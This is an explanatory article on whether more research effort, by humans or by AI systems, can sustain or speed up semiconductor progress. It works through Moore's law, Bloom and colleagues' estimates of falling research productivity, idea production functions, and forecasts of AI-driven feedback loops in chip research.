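# Can more researchers, human or AI, reverse the slowdown in semiconductor progress?

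## Moore's law, research effort and research productivity

Semiconductor progress means that computer chips come to hold more components, perform more operations per second and cost less for the work they do. For about half a century, the number of components on a leading chip doubled roughly every two years. Companies kept up this pace by paying for more and more research. Economists and technology forecasters disagree about whether still more research, by people or AI systems, could restore or even exceed that pace.

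A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wiring that connects them. A modern processor has billions of transistors. Factories called fabs build many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, by laying down and etching one patterned layer after another. Each generation of this manufacturing technology is called a process node. Companies sell nodes under names such as "2 nanometre", but these names no longer match the size of any part of the transistor.

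Several kinds of organisation do semiconductor research. Chip designers such as NVIDIA work out how to arrange transistors into circuits. Fab operators such as TSMC in Taiwan develop process nodes, and toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML develop the machines that fabs use. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. Universities and public laboratories study materials and devices that may be many years from production. The research therefore ranges from writing circuit-design software, which requires a computer, to running test wafers through a new machine, which requires a fab.

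### Moore's law

Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he published the forecast that became Moore's law. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reasoned from cost. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more components, so each one costs less. But more complex chips fail more often in manufacturing, and beyond some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, which would take it to 65,000 by 1975. He extrapolated from only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast.

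A decade later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, found that complexity had kept doubling every year, growing about 65,000-fold since 1959. He attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that left less of the chip's surface idle. Moore thought engineers had nearly exhausted this source, with at most another factor of four to come. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

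People now use "Moore's law" to mean the two-year version. The Computer History Museum describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the industry adopted it as a schedule and engineers had to find the improvements needed to meet it. Companies could respond to harder problems by hiring more people, so the steady trend does not show that progress came easily.

A transistor count that doubles every two years grows at a continuously compounded rate of about 35 percent a year. This follows from the "rule of 70", which divides 70 by the doubling time in years. The count is therefore about 41 percent higher at the end of each year than at the start. Price-performance, the number of computing operations per second per dollar, also depends on what chips cost and how fast they run, so it can grow at a different rate from the transistor count.

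### Research effort and research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of a technology into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If it stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can produce exponential growth forever, and doubling that number doubles the growth rate. For chips, Bloom and colleagues assumed steady growth of 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014 and found that the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

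Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing companies' research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research in a year when a skilled worker costs $100,000. Its research effort is 10,000, even if it employs only 4,000 people and spends the rest on equipment. The method also gives less weight to less talented researchers if they earn less. Dividing by wages is necessary because wages rise as an economy grows. Without this adjustment, the same team would cost more each year and appear to become less productive even if it kept delivering the same growth.

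### The idea production function

The equation above gives no reason why research productivity should fall. For that, economists use an idea production function, in a form that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · S^λ

A is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors on a chip, and S is research effort at a given moment. α is a scaling constant, and a higher α means more growth from the same effort at the same level of technology.

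The exponent β measures diminishing returns. When the technology improves by one percent, research productivity falls by β percent. If β is zero, ideas don't get harder to find as the technology improves, and the higher β is, the faster they do.

The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, describes how the work of people doing research at the same time adds up. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth at that moment. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because teams pursue the same idea, doubling the number raises growth by only 41 percent. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their benchmark, partly because wages already correct for declining talent and partly because a gradual expansion should cause less duplication than a sudden one. They also note that economists have not agreed on a value, and that λ could exceed 1 if researchers benefit from each other's presence.

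If λ is 1, growth stays at a constant rate g only if the product A^(−β) · S stays the same. Since A grows at rate g, A^(−β) shrinks at rate βg, so S has to grow at rate βg. Steady progress therefore requires exponentially growing research effort. Chip density grew 35 percent a year, while research effort rose, and research productivity fell, by about 7 percent a year. From these rates, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 7/35, or 0.2, for Moore's law. Their estimate for the US economy as a whole is above 3, so by this measure diminishing returns in chips have been mild.

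Many writers on AI prefer to use the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The input is cumulative because technology builds on all the work done so far. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that doubling the workforce overnight does not double the level of technology overnight.

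The link between r and β follows from the production function. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) rearrange it to show that A^β increases in each period by an amount proportional to S^λ. If λ is again 1, the sum of these increases is proportional to all the research done to date. Once the starting level of A^β is small compared with that sum, A^β is also proportional to total research, and A is proportional to the total raised to the power 1/β. Doubling the total then multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings, so r equals 1/β, or 5 when β is 0.2. With duplication, the general formula is r = λ/β.

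For example, an industry might start with 1,000 researchers and growth of 35 percent a year, with β at 0.2 and λ at 1. It can either expand its research effort by 7 percent a year or hold it fixed.

| | Effort grows 7% a year: researchers | Chip level | Growth rate | Effort fixed: researchers | Chip level | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1 | 35% | 1,000 | 1 | 35% |
| Year 10 | 2,000 | 33 | 35% | 1,000 | 14 | 21% |
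| Year 20 | 4,100 | 1,100 | 35% | 1,000 | 80 | 15% |

On the expanding path, the number of researchers doubles twice in twenty years and the technology doubles ten times, so r is 5. With a fixed workforce, progress continues, but the doubling time rises from two years to nearly five by the end of the period. Returning to 35 percent annual growth in year 20 would take a workforce of 2,400 researchers immediately, and 7 percent more every year after that.

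A one-time expansion, by contrast, raises growth only temporarily. Suppose the industry on the expanding path doubles its workforce overnight and then goes back to adding 7 percent a year. Growth jumps from 35 percent to 70 percent, then falls back towards 35 as the faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, derives a formula for the speed of such adjustments. With these numbers, half of the extra growth is gone in about six years. The industry still ends up permanently ahead of its old schedule, by about ten years.

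One caution about these parameters is that research productivity measures percentage improvements, not the number of transistors added. On the expanding path in the table, it falls to a quarter of its initial value, yet each researcher in year 20 adds about 270 times as many transistors to the chip per year as a researcher did at the start. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their definition for convenience, and that in some ways it would be more accurate to ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

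A long stretch of steady growth also gives an estimate of r without separating λ from β. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of 5 whether λ is 1 and β is 0.2, or λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Both pairs fit the same history, but after a sudden tenfold increase in researchers, growth would initially rise tenfold with the first pair and only about threefold with the second. Erdil and colleagues consider dividing growth rates suitable only for rough estimates. Better methods need more data, and they report that in practice the data often cannot show that measured research inputs have any effect.

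### What "reversing the slowdown" could mean

In the figures Bloom and colleagues use, chip density keeps growing at the same rate, and the slowdown is a fall in research productivity. Whether growth has also slowed since then depends on how it is measured. Reversing the slowdown could therefore mean at least three things.

Better design software or an AI assistant might make each researcher more productive, which would raise α in the equation. After a one-time improvement, growth would rise and then fade, as it does after the one-time doubling of the workforce described above. To hold growth at 35 percent with constant research effort, tools would have to keep raising researchers' productivity by 7 percent a year.

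Reversing the slowdown could also mean restoring the old growth rate by adding researchers, while research productivity continues to fall. The industry sustained Moore's law this way in the past, and AI systems that do the work of researchers would be a new source of research labor. If an AI system did a researcher's job for a tenth of the wage, it would count as a tenth of a researcher in the spending measure, and research productivity would appear to rise. If it were counted as a full researcher, the statistics would instead show an increase in research effort.

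The most ambitious meaning is acceleration, where the growth rate itself keeps rising. This requires a feedback loop in which better chips run more AI researchers, who then design better chips. Davidson and colleagues give the condition as r above 1. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, replacing S with A in the production function makes growth proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases as chips improve whenever λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. Without the loop, a high r does not produce acceleration. An r of about 5 was compatible with decades of steady growth because the supply of human researchers did not double every time A did.

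People who seem to disagree about the slowdown are often answering different questions. Someone who accepts the finding of Bloom and colleagues can still expect acceleration, since a β of 0.2 easily satisfies the condition. Someone who thinks experiments in fabs will limit the pace of progress can agree that AI makes chip designers much more productive and still reject the feedback loop. An economist who doubts that research productivity ever fell is questioning whether there is a decline to reverse, not how fast chips would improve with a million AI researchers working on them.

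## The evidence that each doubling of chip density takes more research

The claim that chip research has become less productive rests mainly on one data series, which Bloom and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They compared companies' actual research spending with growth in transistor counts, which they assumed was a constant 35 percent a year.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured chip research

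The series runs from 1971 to 2014 and covers 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. Bloom and colleagues made sure to include early leaders that are now less well known, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Leaving them out would understate research in the 1970s and overstate the later increase.

Some of the biggest spenders were conglomerates such as IBM, RCA, Toshiba and Samsung, which did research on many products besides chips. Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of this research concerned chips. If 20 percent of a conglomerate's recent patents were in the international patent class for semiconductor devices, they counted 20 percent of its research spending. They counted all the research spending of specialists such as Intel.

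They then divided total spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. They acknowledge that as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented. Graduate pay would then rise more slowly than the pay of a worker of constant ability, and research effort would appear to grow faster than it did. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of the wage, and got similar results.

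The resulting 18-fold rise in research effort amounts to 6.8 percent a year, so research productivity halved about every ten years. If research productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, growth would have become 18 times as fast. Transistor counts would have been growing by 630 percent a year in 2014, doubling every six weeks.

Modest errors in measuring output cannot explain a gap this large. Bloom and colleagues point out that when research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years, constant research productivity would require the growth rate to double just as often. Understating growth by a fixed amount each year would not explain why no such acceleration was measured. If chip progress has in fact slowed, research productivity has fallen even further than they estimate.

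If we assume that transistor counts grow at the same rate every year, we cannot tell from the data whether chips improved faster when companies did more research. The data show that progress continued while research effort rose 18-fold, but not how much slower progress would have been without that increase. Any estimate of that depends on the idea production function being correct.

The decade from 2000 to 2010 offers a rough check on the formula. *Eroom's law strikes again*, a Soft Machines blog post that plots the same spending data adjusted for inflation, shows that research spending levelled off around 2000 and rose again from 2010. With a β of 0.2 and a λ of 1, ten years of flat research effort should have slowed growth from 35 percent to about 21 percent. Yet Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts doubled every two years throughout. Either growth slowed and their assumption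 conceals it, or the formula fits poorly over a single decade. Delays between research and production could explain a poor fit, since a chip that reached the market in 2005 drew on research from the 1990s. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) criticises Bloom and colleagues for ignoring such delays.

### How much the result depends on what counts as chip research

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with several definitions of chip research. In the table below, β is the annual growth of research effort divided by 35, and r is 1/β, both assuming λ is 1.

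| Research counted | Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |

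The broad definition counts all of the specialists' research and part of the conglomerates'. The baseline appears to be the same definition with every company at full weight. The narrow definition applies the patent share to specialists as well. The share of Intel's patents in the semiconductor class fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010, so the narrow definition excludes more than nine-tenths of Intel's later research. Intel was still a chip company in 2010, so the eightfold increase is probably too low.

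Giving conglomerates half weight allows for the chance that even their semiconductor patents covered more than the chips Moore's law describes. It also halves the weight of newer companies that specialise in memory chips, such as Micron and SK Hynix. The adjustment raises the measured increase in research effort, presumably because conglomerates did so much of the early research.

Intel's figures alone are a poor measure of the difficulty of chip research. In 1971, Intel was three years old and accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry total. Its research grew 347-fold largely because it went from a start-up to one of the world's biggest chip companies and took over work that others had done before. For the whole industry, plausible values are about 0.14 to 0.22 for β and about 4.6 to 7.3 for r.

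Early research is the hardest part to count, so the estimates have changed a great deal. In their January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort had risen 78-fold, with a range from 25-fold to 1,382-fold. That draft left out much of the chip research at large conglomerates, which they said they were working to recover using patent data. By September, their baseline estimate was 18-fold. Over the same months, Intel's estimated share of the industry's 1971 research fell from 2.7 percent to 0.4 percent, which implies that the estimate of total research in that year grew roughly sevenfold. The revision lowered β from 0.29 to 0.19 and raised r from 3.5 to 5.1.

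The estimate may need more corrections of this kind. The series covers only companies, not universities or public laboratories. Bloom and colleagues argue that omitted research biases the result only if it grew more slowly than the research they measured. If public research was a larger part of the total in 1971 than in 2014, which is plausible for a young technology, total effort rose less than 18-fold. Dividing by wages may also not fully correct for declining talent. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2023), who argue that the last researcher hired can be less productive than the average researcher even after this adjustment. Both problems would make the true β smaller than 0.2.

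Duplication works in the same direction. If λ is 0.75, an 18-fold rise in research effort has the effect of only a ninefold rise, and research productivity falls by a factor of nine. Adjusting for duplication changes β but not r.

In one set of tests, the published version also drops the assumption of constant growth. Bloom and colleagues instead measure progress by the chip industry's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. On this measure, research productivity fell by a factor of 5 to 13 between 1975 and 2011, depending on which research is counted. Even the smallest of these declines was 3.2 percent a year.

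Measuring computing power instead of transistor counts gives a much steeper decline. The blog Soft Machines argues that computing power is what users care about. Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors could also run faster without producing more heat per unit of area, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. When it ended, transistor counts kept rising but processors improved more slowly. Microprocessor performance grew 52 percent a year from 1984 to 2003, then 23 percent, and only 9 percent from 2011 to 2014. By the blog's estimate, the research spending needed to double processing power rose about 18 percent a year. The calculation is crude, since it uses unsmoothed yearly figures and adjusts for inflation instead of wages. It also measures only microprocessor performance, although chip companies spent part of their research on other goals, such as lower power use.

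Research productivity falls on all of these measures. A review essay from the OECD finds considerable agreement, even among economists who dispute what the decline means, that constant percentage gains have tended to require growing research effort. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that needing many more researchers is hardly surprising once chips are 32 million times as dense. The cause of the decline is less certain. Bloom and colleagues note that established companies may have shifted towards "defensive" research, which protects their market position without improving the technology much.

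### Why research productivity fell so fast in chips

Estimates of β suggest that chips have the smallest diminishing returns of any field in which Bloom and colleagues found declining research productivity. This is the case even though research productivity fell faster for chips, at 6.8 percent a year, than for the US economy as a whole, at about 5 percent.

The two facts are consistent because, when growth is steady, research productivity must fall exactly as fast as research effort rises, whether ideas are running out quickly or slowly. The 6.8 percent therefore measures how fast companies expanded their research, and β measures how much progress they got for that expansion.

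| | Fall in research productivity per year | β | Fall in research productivity each time the technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 0.2 | 13% |
| Sales of US listed companies | 11.1% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Cotton yields | 3.4% | 2.5 | 82% |
| US economy | 5.1% | 3.4 | 91% |
| Corn yields | 9.9% | 7.2 | 99% |

Annual declines in research productivity can be misleading because they don't show how much progress was made over the same period. Research productivity fell only half as fast in cotton breeding as in chips, but cotton yields also grew slowly. Chip density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling reduced research productivity by only about 13 percent. By comparison, productivity in the US economy takes 47 years to double once at its average growth rate of 1.5 percent a year.

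If returns to research had diminished as steeply for chips as for the whole economy, expanding research by 6.8 percent a year would have increased transistor counts by only 2 percent a year, doubling them every 35 years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies expanded chip research so quickly because chips are useful almost everywhere, which made each improvement worth its rising cost.

Cotton is an exception to the pattern of decline, but under only one of the two ways Bloom and colleagues counted research. When they included research on pesticides and other crop protection, research productivity rose by 1.3 percent a year, which gives a negative β.

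Comparisons of β between fields also depend on how one measures the technology. As Erdil and colleagues note, it is often unclear which version of a measure belongs in the production function. Engineers could measure the same progress in chips by line width instead of transistors per unit area. Halving the width of every line fits four times as many transistors in the same area, so line width improves at half the rate of density, or about 17 percent a year. The same research effort then gives a β of 0.39 and an r of 2.6. The r of 5 applies to transistor counts and does not automatically carry over to speed, cost or usefulness.

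### What more human researchers could achieve

With a β of 0.2, a λ of 1 and initial growth of 35 percent a year, the idea production function gives definite answers about adding people. Because A^β rises by an amount proportional to research effort, it follows a straight line when the number of researchers is fixed:

A^0.2 = 1 + 0.07 · t

Here t is the number of years, and 0.07 is β times the initial growth rate. The growth rate after t years is 35 percent divided by 1 + 0.07t. It halves when 0.07t equals 1, after about 14 years. By then chips are 32 times as dense as at the start, whereas steady growth would have made them about 150 times as dense. The next halving takes twice as long, about 29 years.

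To keep growth at 35 percent for 30 years, research effort must rise by 7 percent a year, so an industry that starts with 1,000 researchers would need 8,200 by the end. The table compares this plan with a fixed staff and with a single, sudden tenfold increase in staff.

| | Fixed at 1,000 researchers | Growing 7% a year from 1,000 | Raised to 10,000 at once, then fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 35% | 35% | 350% |
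| Growth in year 5 | 26% | 35% | 78% |
| Growth in year 13 | 18% | 35% | 35% |
| Growth in year 30 | 11% | 35% | 16% |
| Chip level in year 30 | 290 | 36,000 | 5 million |
| Researcher-years used | 30,000 | 102,000 | 300,000 |

The gradual expansion uses about three and a half times as much research as the fixed staff and ends with chips more than 120 times as good. Because β is small, the additional research still brings a proportionally much larger gain in transistors, even though research has become much harder by year 30.

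After the tenfold increase in researchers, chip density at first doubles about every ten weeks, but its growth slows to less than 80 percent a year by year 5 and returns to 35 percent after about 13 years. Growth then keeps slowing unless the industry resumes adding 7 percent more researchers every year, now from a base of 10,000.

Growth returns to its old rate once research productivity has fallen tenfold, cancelling out the tenfold increase in staff. With a β of 0.2, that happens when A^0.2 has risen tenfold, which means A has risen by a factor of 100,000 (10^5). Chips would reach that level about 20 years earlier than on the steady path.

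The equation sets no limit on how good chips can get, but physics does. Fitting 100,000 times as many transistors on a flat chip of the same size would require shrinking every dimension by a factor of about 300. Parts that are now tens of nanometres apart would be about one atom apart. Stacking transistors in layers would relax this constraint, as would measuring progress by cost or speed. But if less than a 100,000-fold improvement remains possible, the burst would end sooner than the equation implies, and adding still more researchers would not restart it.

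The historical data also support the tenfold case least, since a sudden jump could cause much more duplication than the gradual expansion of the past. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, which fits the history equally well, growth jumps to 111 percent instead of 350 percent and takes nearly 20 years to fall back to 35 percent. In this model, duplication delays the gains but doesn't reduce the eventual total, and the improvement by that time is still 100,000-fold because r is still 5.

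The way one counts research affects the results for gradual expansion less than those for the tenfold increase. On the narrow definition, growth with a fixed staff halves in 21 years, and holding growth at 35 percent for 30 years takes about four times as many researchers. On the broad definition with conglomerates at half weight, growth with a fixed staff halves in 13 years, and holding it at 35 percent takes ten times as many. With the tenfold increase, chips would have improved 20-million-fold on the narrow definition and 40,000-fold on the broad one by the time growth is back at 35 percent. These results differ so much because 1/β is an exponent, so a small change in β has a large effect.

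### Whether the supply of human researchers can keep growing

An eightfold increase in chip research over 30 years has a precedent, since chip companies increased their research 18-fold over 43 years. But chip research was then small enough to draw people and money from the rest of the economy, and this gets harder as the field grows.

If research effort grows by only 1 percent a year instead of 7, growth in chip density eventually settles at 5 percent a year, which is a doubling every 14 years. Bloom and colleagues compare the need for ever more research to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where people must run just to stay in the same place. They warn that slower growth in research could slow economic growth, and suggest it may already have contributed to weak productivity growth around the world.

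Population growth alone cannot come close to supplying 7 percent a year. The world's population is growing by less than 1 percent a year, and the rate is falling. If the number of chip researchers grew by 1 percent a year from now on, the growth rate of chip density would halve in about 18 years, compared with 14 if the number did not grow.

The rest of the increase has to come from a rising share of people who do chip research. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, that share must double about every 12 years. This can continue for several decades from a low starting point, but not indefinitely. Intel spent $12 billion on research in 2015, equivalent to 120,000 effective researchers at $100,000 per skilled worker. If that number grew by 7 percent a year, Intel alone would have about a million effective researchers after 30 years and 130 million after a century.

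Chip research may run short of money before it runs short of researchers. The blog Soft Machines notes that Intel's research budget in 2015 was only a little smaller than all the research spending of the UK government, and gives a projected cost of more than $100 billion for the next doubling of processor power. By the 10-nanometre process node, only Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries were still competing at the frontier of chip manufacturing, and GlobalFoundries then withdrew from the race to 7 nanometres. The blog concludes that companies will stop investing once improvements no longer repay their cost, and judged that point to be close, but chip companies have kept raising their research budgets since then. Bloom and colleagues' explanation for the rapid growth of chip research implies that demand for better chips can support rising costs for a long time.

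Larger budgets also do not buy proportionally more research. Erdil and colleagues point out that when an industry already employs many of the available experts, extra spending partly raises the price of research. Companies bid against each other for the same engineers, so part of the new money goes to higher pay. Dividing spending by the average wage of all college graduates misses this effect if chip engineers' pay rises faster than that average.

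Training new experts also takes time, probably more than it used to. Bloom and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones (2009), who found that inventors were older when they got their first patent and that research teams had grown. Jones attributes this to people having to learn more before they can advance a field. If this holds for chips, each new researcher spends fewer years at the frontier, and a company that decides to expand today benefits only much later.

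China and India are the largest potential source of additional researchers. Each has about 1.4 billion people, a growing number of whom can train as engineers. Charles Jones considers the two countries an important reason why research worldwide could keep growing for some time despite slower population growth. But if the number of chip researchers has to grow by 7 percent a year, doubling the world's pool would cover only ten years of that growth, and tripling it would cover about 16. China's population is already shrinking, so any increase there has to come from a larger share of people entering research.

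New researchers also need to work on problems that others have not yet solved. If a Chinese company spends a billion dollars to reproduce a machine that ASML already sells, measured research effort rises, but the best available chips do not improve. Export controls that keep Chinese companies from buying such machines make this duplication more likely. Once those companies catch up, the same engineers could add to progress at the frontier, so China's contribution would lag behind its research spending.

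## The case that AI researchers would outrun the growing difficulty

AI researchers run on chips, so when chips become twice as good for the same price, the same budget can run about twice as many AI researchers. Some forecasters therefore expect better chips to increase the number of AI researchers faster than chip research gets harder.

### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that while research effort on chips rose 18-fold, as Bloom and colleagues found, the number of computing operations per second that a dollar buys rose about a million-fold. He used this comparison to counter the view that the rise in research effort means progress must eventually stop.

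A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings, and an 18-fold increase is a little over four, so computing doubled four to five times for each doubling of research effort. Shulman then supposes that AI does the research. Twice as many computers can run twice as many AI workers, which can work on separate design problems at once. A million times as much computing could therefore run a million times as many researchers, while the industry needed only 18 times as many to achieve that increase.

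Suppose 1,000 AI researchers work on improving chips, and the chips they run on become twice as good. The same computing budget now runs 2,000 of them. If β is 0.2, keeping up the old pace takes only about 15 percent more researchers, or 1,150 in total. The surplus of 850 speeds up progress, so the next doubling takes less time, and the one after that takes less still.

Shulman cautions that if research also needs inputs that do not grow with computing, those inputs eventually become a bottleneck. He also thinks the ratio of four to five has fallen a little as Moore's law nears its end, though by less than one might expect, because research effort has been growing more slowly too.

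### Checking the figures

Shulman's million-fold figure is for price-performance, but Bloom and colleagues measured transistor counts. At 35 percent a year, transistor counts grow about 3.4 million-fold in 43 years, which is close to Shulman's figure.

Price-performance data suggest an even larger improvement. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that computer power grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, while a million-fold improvement in 43 years requires only 38 percent a year. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, which draws on the same data, estimates that price-performance improved about tenfold every four years in the 1980s and 1990s, or 100,000-fold over the two decades. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation then kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the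 decline began to slow and when Bloom and colleagues' series ends.

On this evidence, a ratio of four to five is conservative for price-performance. But the choice of measure matters a great deal. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus estimates that computers have improved on hand calculation by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard. The 18-fold figure also leaves out work that improves price-performance, such as the design of the rest of the computer.

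A more serious problem is that Shulman treats the 18-fold increase as growth in the labour force, although it includes spending on equipment and materials, such as test wafers and time on expensive machines. Faster chips can run more AI researchers, but they do not supply more wafers or machine time.

### The feedback loop in numbers

To model the loop, we can replace research effort in the idea production function with chip performance, A, which starts at 1. With a β of 0.2, a λ of 1 and initial growth of 35 percent a year, this gives:

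growth rate of A = 35% × A^(−0.2) × A = 35% × A^0.8

Each time chips double, growth becomes 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast. The first doubling takes about 18 months, the second 10 and the third 6. Because each doubling takes only 57 percent as long as the one before, even an endless series of them fits into a finite time. The exact solution is:

A^(−0.8) = 1 − 0.28 · t

Here t is the number of years, and 0.28 is 0.8 times 0.35. The right-hand side reaches zero after about 3.6 years, when A becomes infinite.

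This calculation assumes that AI replaces every research input, including equipment. Suppose instead that it replaces only human thought, and that thought makes up 60 percent of the inputs. If spending on everything else stays fixed, the simplest assumption is that research effort grows in proportion to A^0.6. Growth is then proportional to A^0.4, so it becomes 1.32 times as fast each time A doubles, and the equation diverges after about 7 years.

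| Time taken by | 1,000 people | People growing 7% a year | AI replaces 60% of inputs | AI replaces all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2.1 years | 2 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| Second doubling | 2.4 years | 2 years | 1.3 years | 10 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.7 years | 2 years | 7 months | 2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 7.4 years | 2 years | 7 weeks | 4 days |
| All ten | 43 years | 20 years | 6.7 years | 3.6 years |

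Growth accelerates slowly at first. Even when AI replaces all inputs, the first doubling comes only about six months earlier than on the old trend, because the calculation starts with the same research effort as before. If companies could immediately run far more AI researchers than they now have human ones, growth would also jump at the start.

Duplication also slows the loop. The other pair of values that fits the history is a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1. With these values, growth is again proportional to A^0.4 if AI replaces all inputs, so the equation diverges after 7 years instead of 3.6. If AI replaces only 60 percent of inputs, divergence takes about 14 years. Since r is still 5 in both cases, a high r implies that progress would accelerate, but not how quickly.

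Chips cannot improve infinitely, so the equation must stop holding before it diverges. As chips approach physical limits, β rises and r eventually falls below 1, at which point growth stops accelerating. Fabs also need more time to make the improved chips than a doubling every four days would allow. Tasks that AI cannot speed up may limit progress long before either of these constraints does. The equation is more useful for the first few doublings. If only five more were possible, for example, the loop would complete them in 3.3 years with all inputs replaced, or 5.4 years with 60 percent replaced, compared with ten years on the old trend.

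### Estimates of r when AI does the research

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research group Forethought, estimate r for AI researchers by adjusting its historical value. They start from a value of about 5 for computing operations per dollar, taken from a model Davidson built for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2023.

They first assume that human thought makes up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers r to about 3. They then double r to 6 because companies can use better chips both to run more copies of an AI and to train a larger, more capable model. Davidson estimates that doubling the computing used in training at least doubles the useful work a model does with each unit of computing. Doubling chip performance would then double research labor twice.

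Finally, they reduce r to about 4 because researchers have already found the easiest improvements. They then reduce it further, by an unstated amount, because experts warn that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They still consider r "comfortably above 1".

The table shows what each value implies in the feedback equation, with λ at 1 and initial growth at 35 percent. In the last row, β rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

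| Adjustment | r | Growth after each doubling | Equation diverges after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces all inputs | 5 | 1.74 times as fast | 3.6 years |
| AI replaces only human thought | 3 | 1.32 times as fast | 7.1 years |
| Better chips also train better AI | 6 | 2 times as fast | 2.9 years |
| Improvements are harder to find | 4 | 1.87 times as fast | 3.2 years |

The third step raises r the most. Without it, r would be about 2, which is still enough for acceleration. Growth would then become 1.23 times as fast with each doubling, and the equation would diverge after nine and a half years.

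Davidson and colleagues nevertheless put the chance that chip research alone could sustain accelerating progress at only about 65 percent. Their best estimate of 4 is well above the required threshold of 1, so they evidently think the estimate could be far off. They call their work a rough research note, and their 65 percent leaves aside regulation and other human obstacles.

The estimate in Davidson's 2023 report gives Shulman's argument less support than it might seem to, because it is not independent of Shulman's own. Shulman says in the interview with Patel that the report grew out of his earlier work and that he advised on it.

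The weakest assumption in this argument may be that more computing produces proportionally more useful thought. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an opposing view, called the "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science take exponentially more computing for each additional step of progress. If research is like this, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Research effort would then grow with the logarithm of A. Even with a β of 0.2, difficulty grows as A^0.2, which eventually outgrows any logarithm, so chip progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

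Yudkowsky himself expects much higher returns. He points out that evolution did not need exponentially more time to produce each large gain in the intelligence of human ancestors. But this is evidence about making minds more capable, and we can't infer from it how much a more capable mind would improve a chip.

### Three feedback loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of fabs can make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more fabs, which make more chips.

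Only the chip technology loop makes chips better, but the other two could provide more researchers to work on it. Better software gets more research out of existing chips, and more fabs produce more chips to run AI on. When the loops operate together, their r values are added. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance of acceleration at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and 90 percent for all three.

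They expect AI companies to automate software research first, since it needs no physical work and the companies have all the data on how their own staff do it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that do not build AI, the tasks are more varied, and testing an idea can require a physical experiment. If software comes first, AI may already be much better and cheaper to run by the time it can do chip research. Chip research would then get a sudden increase in effort, like the tenfold increase in staff considered earlier, and depend on the loop only afterwards.

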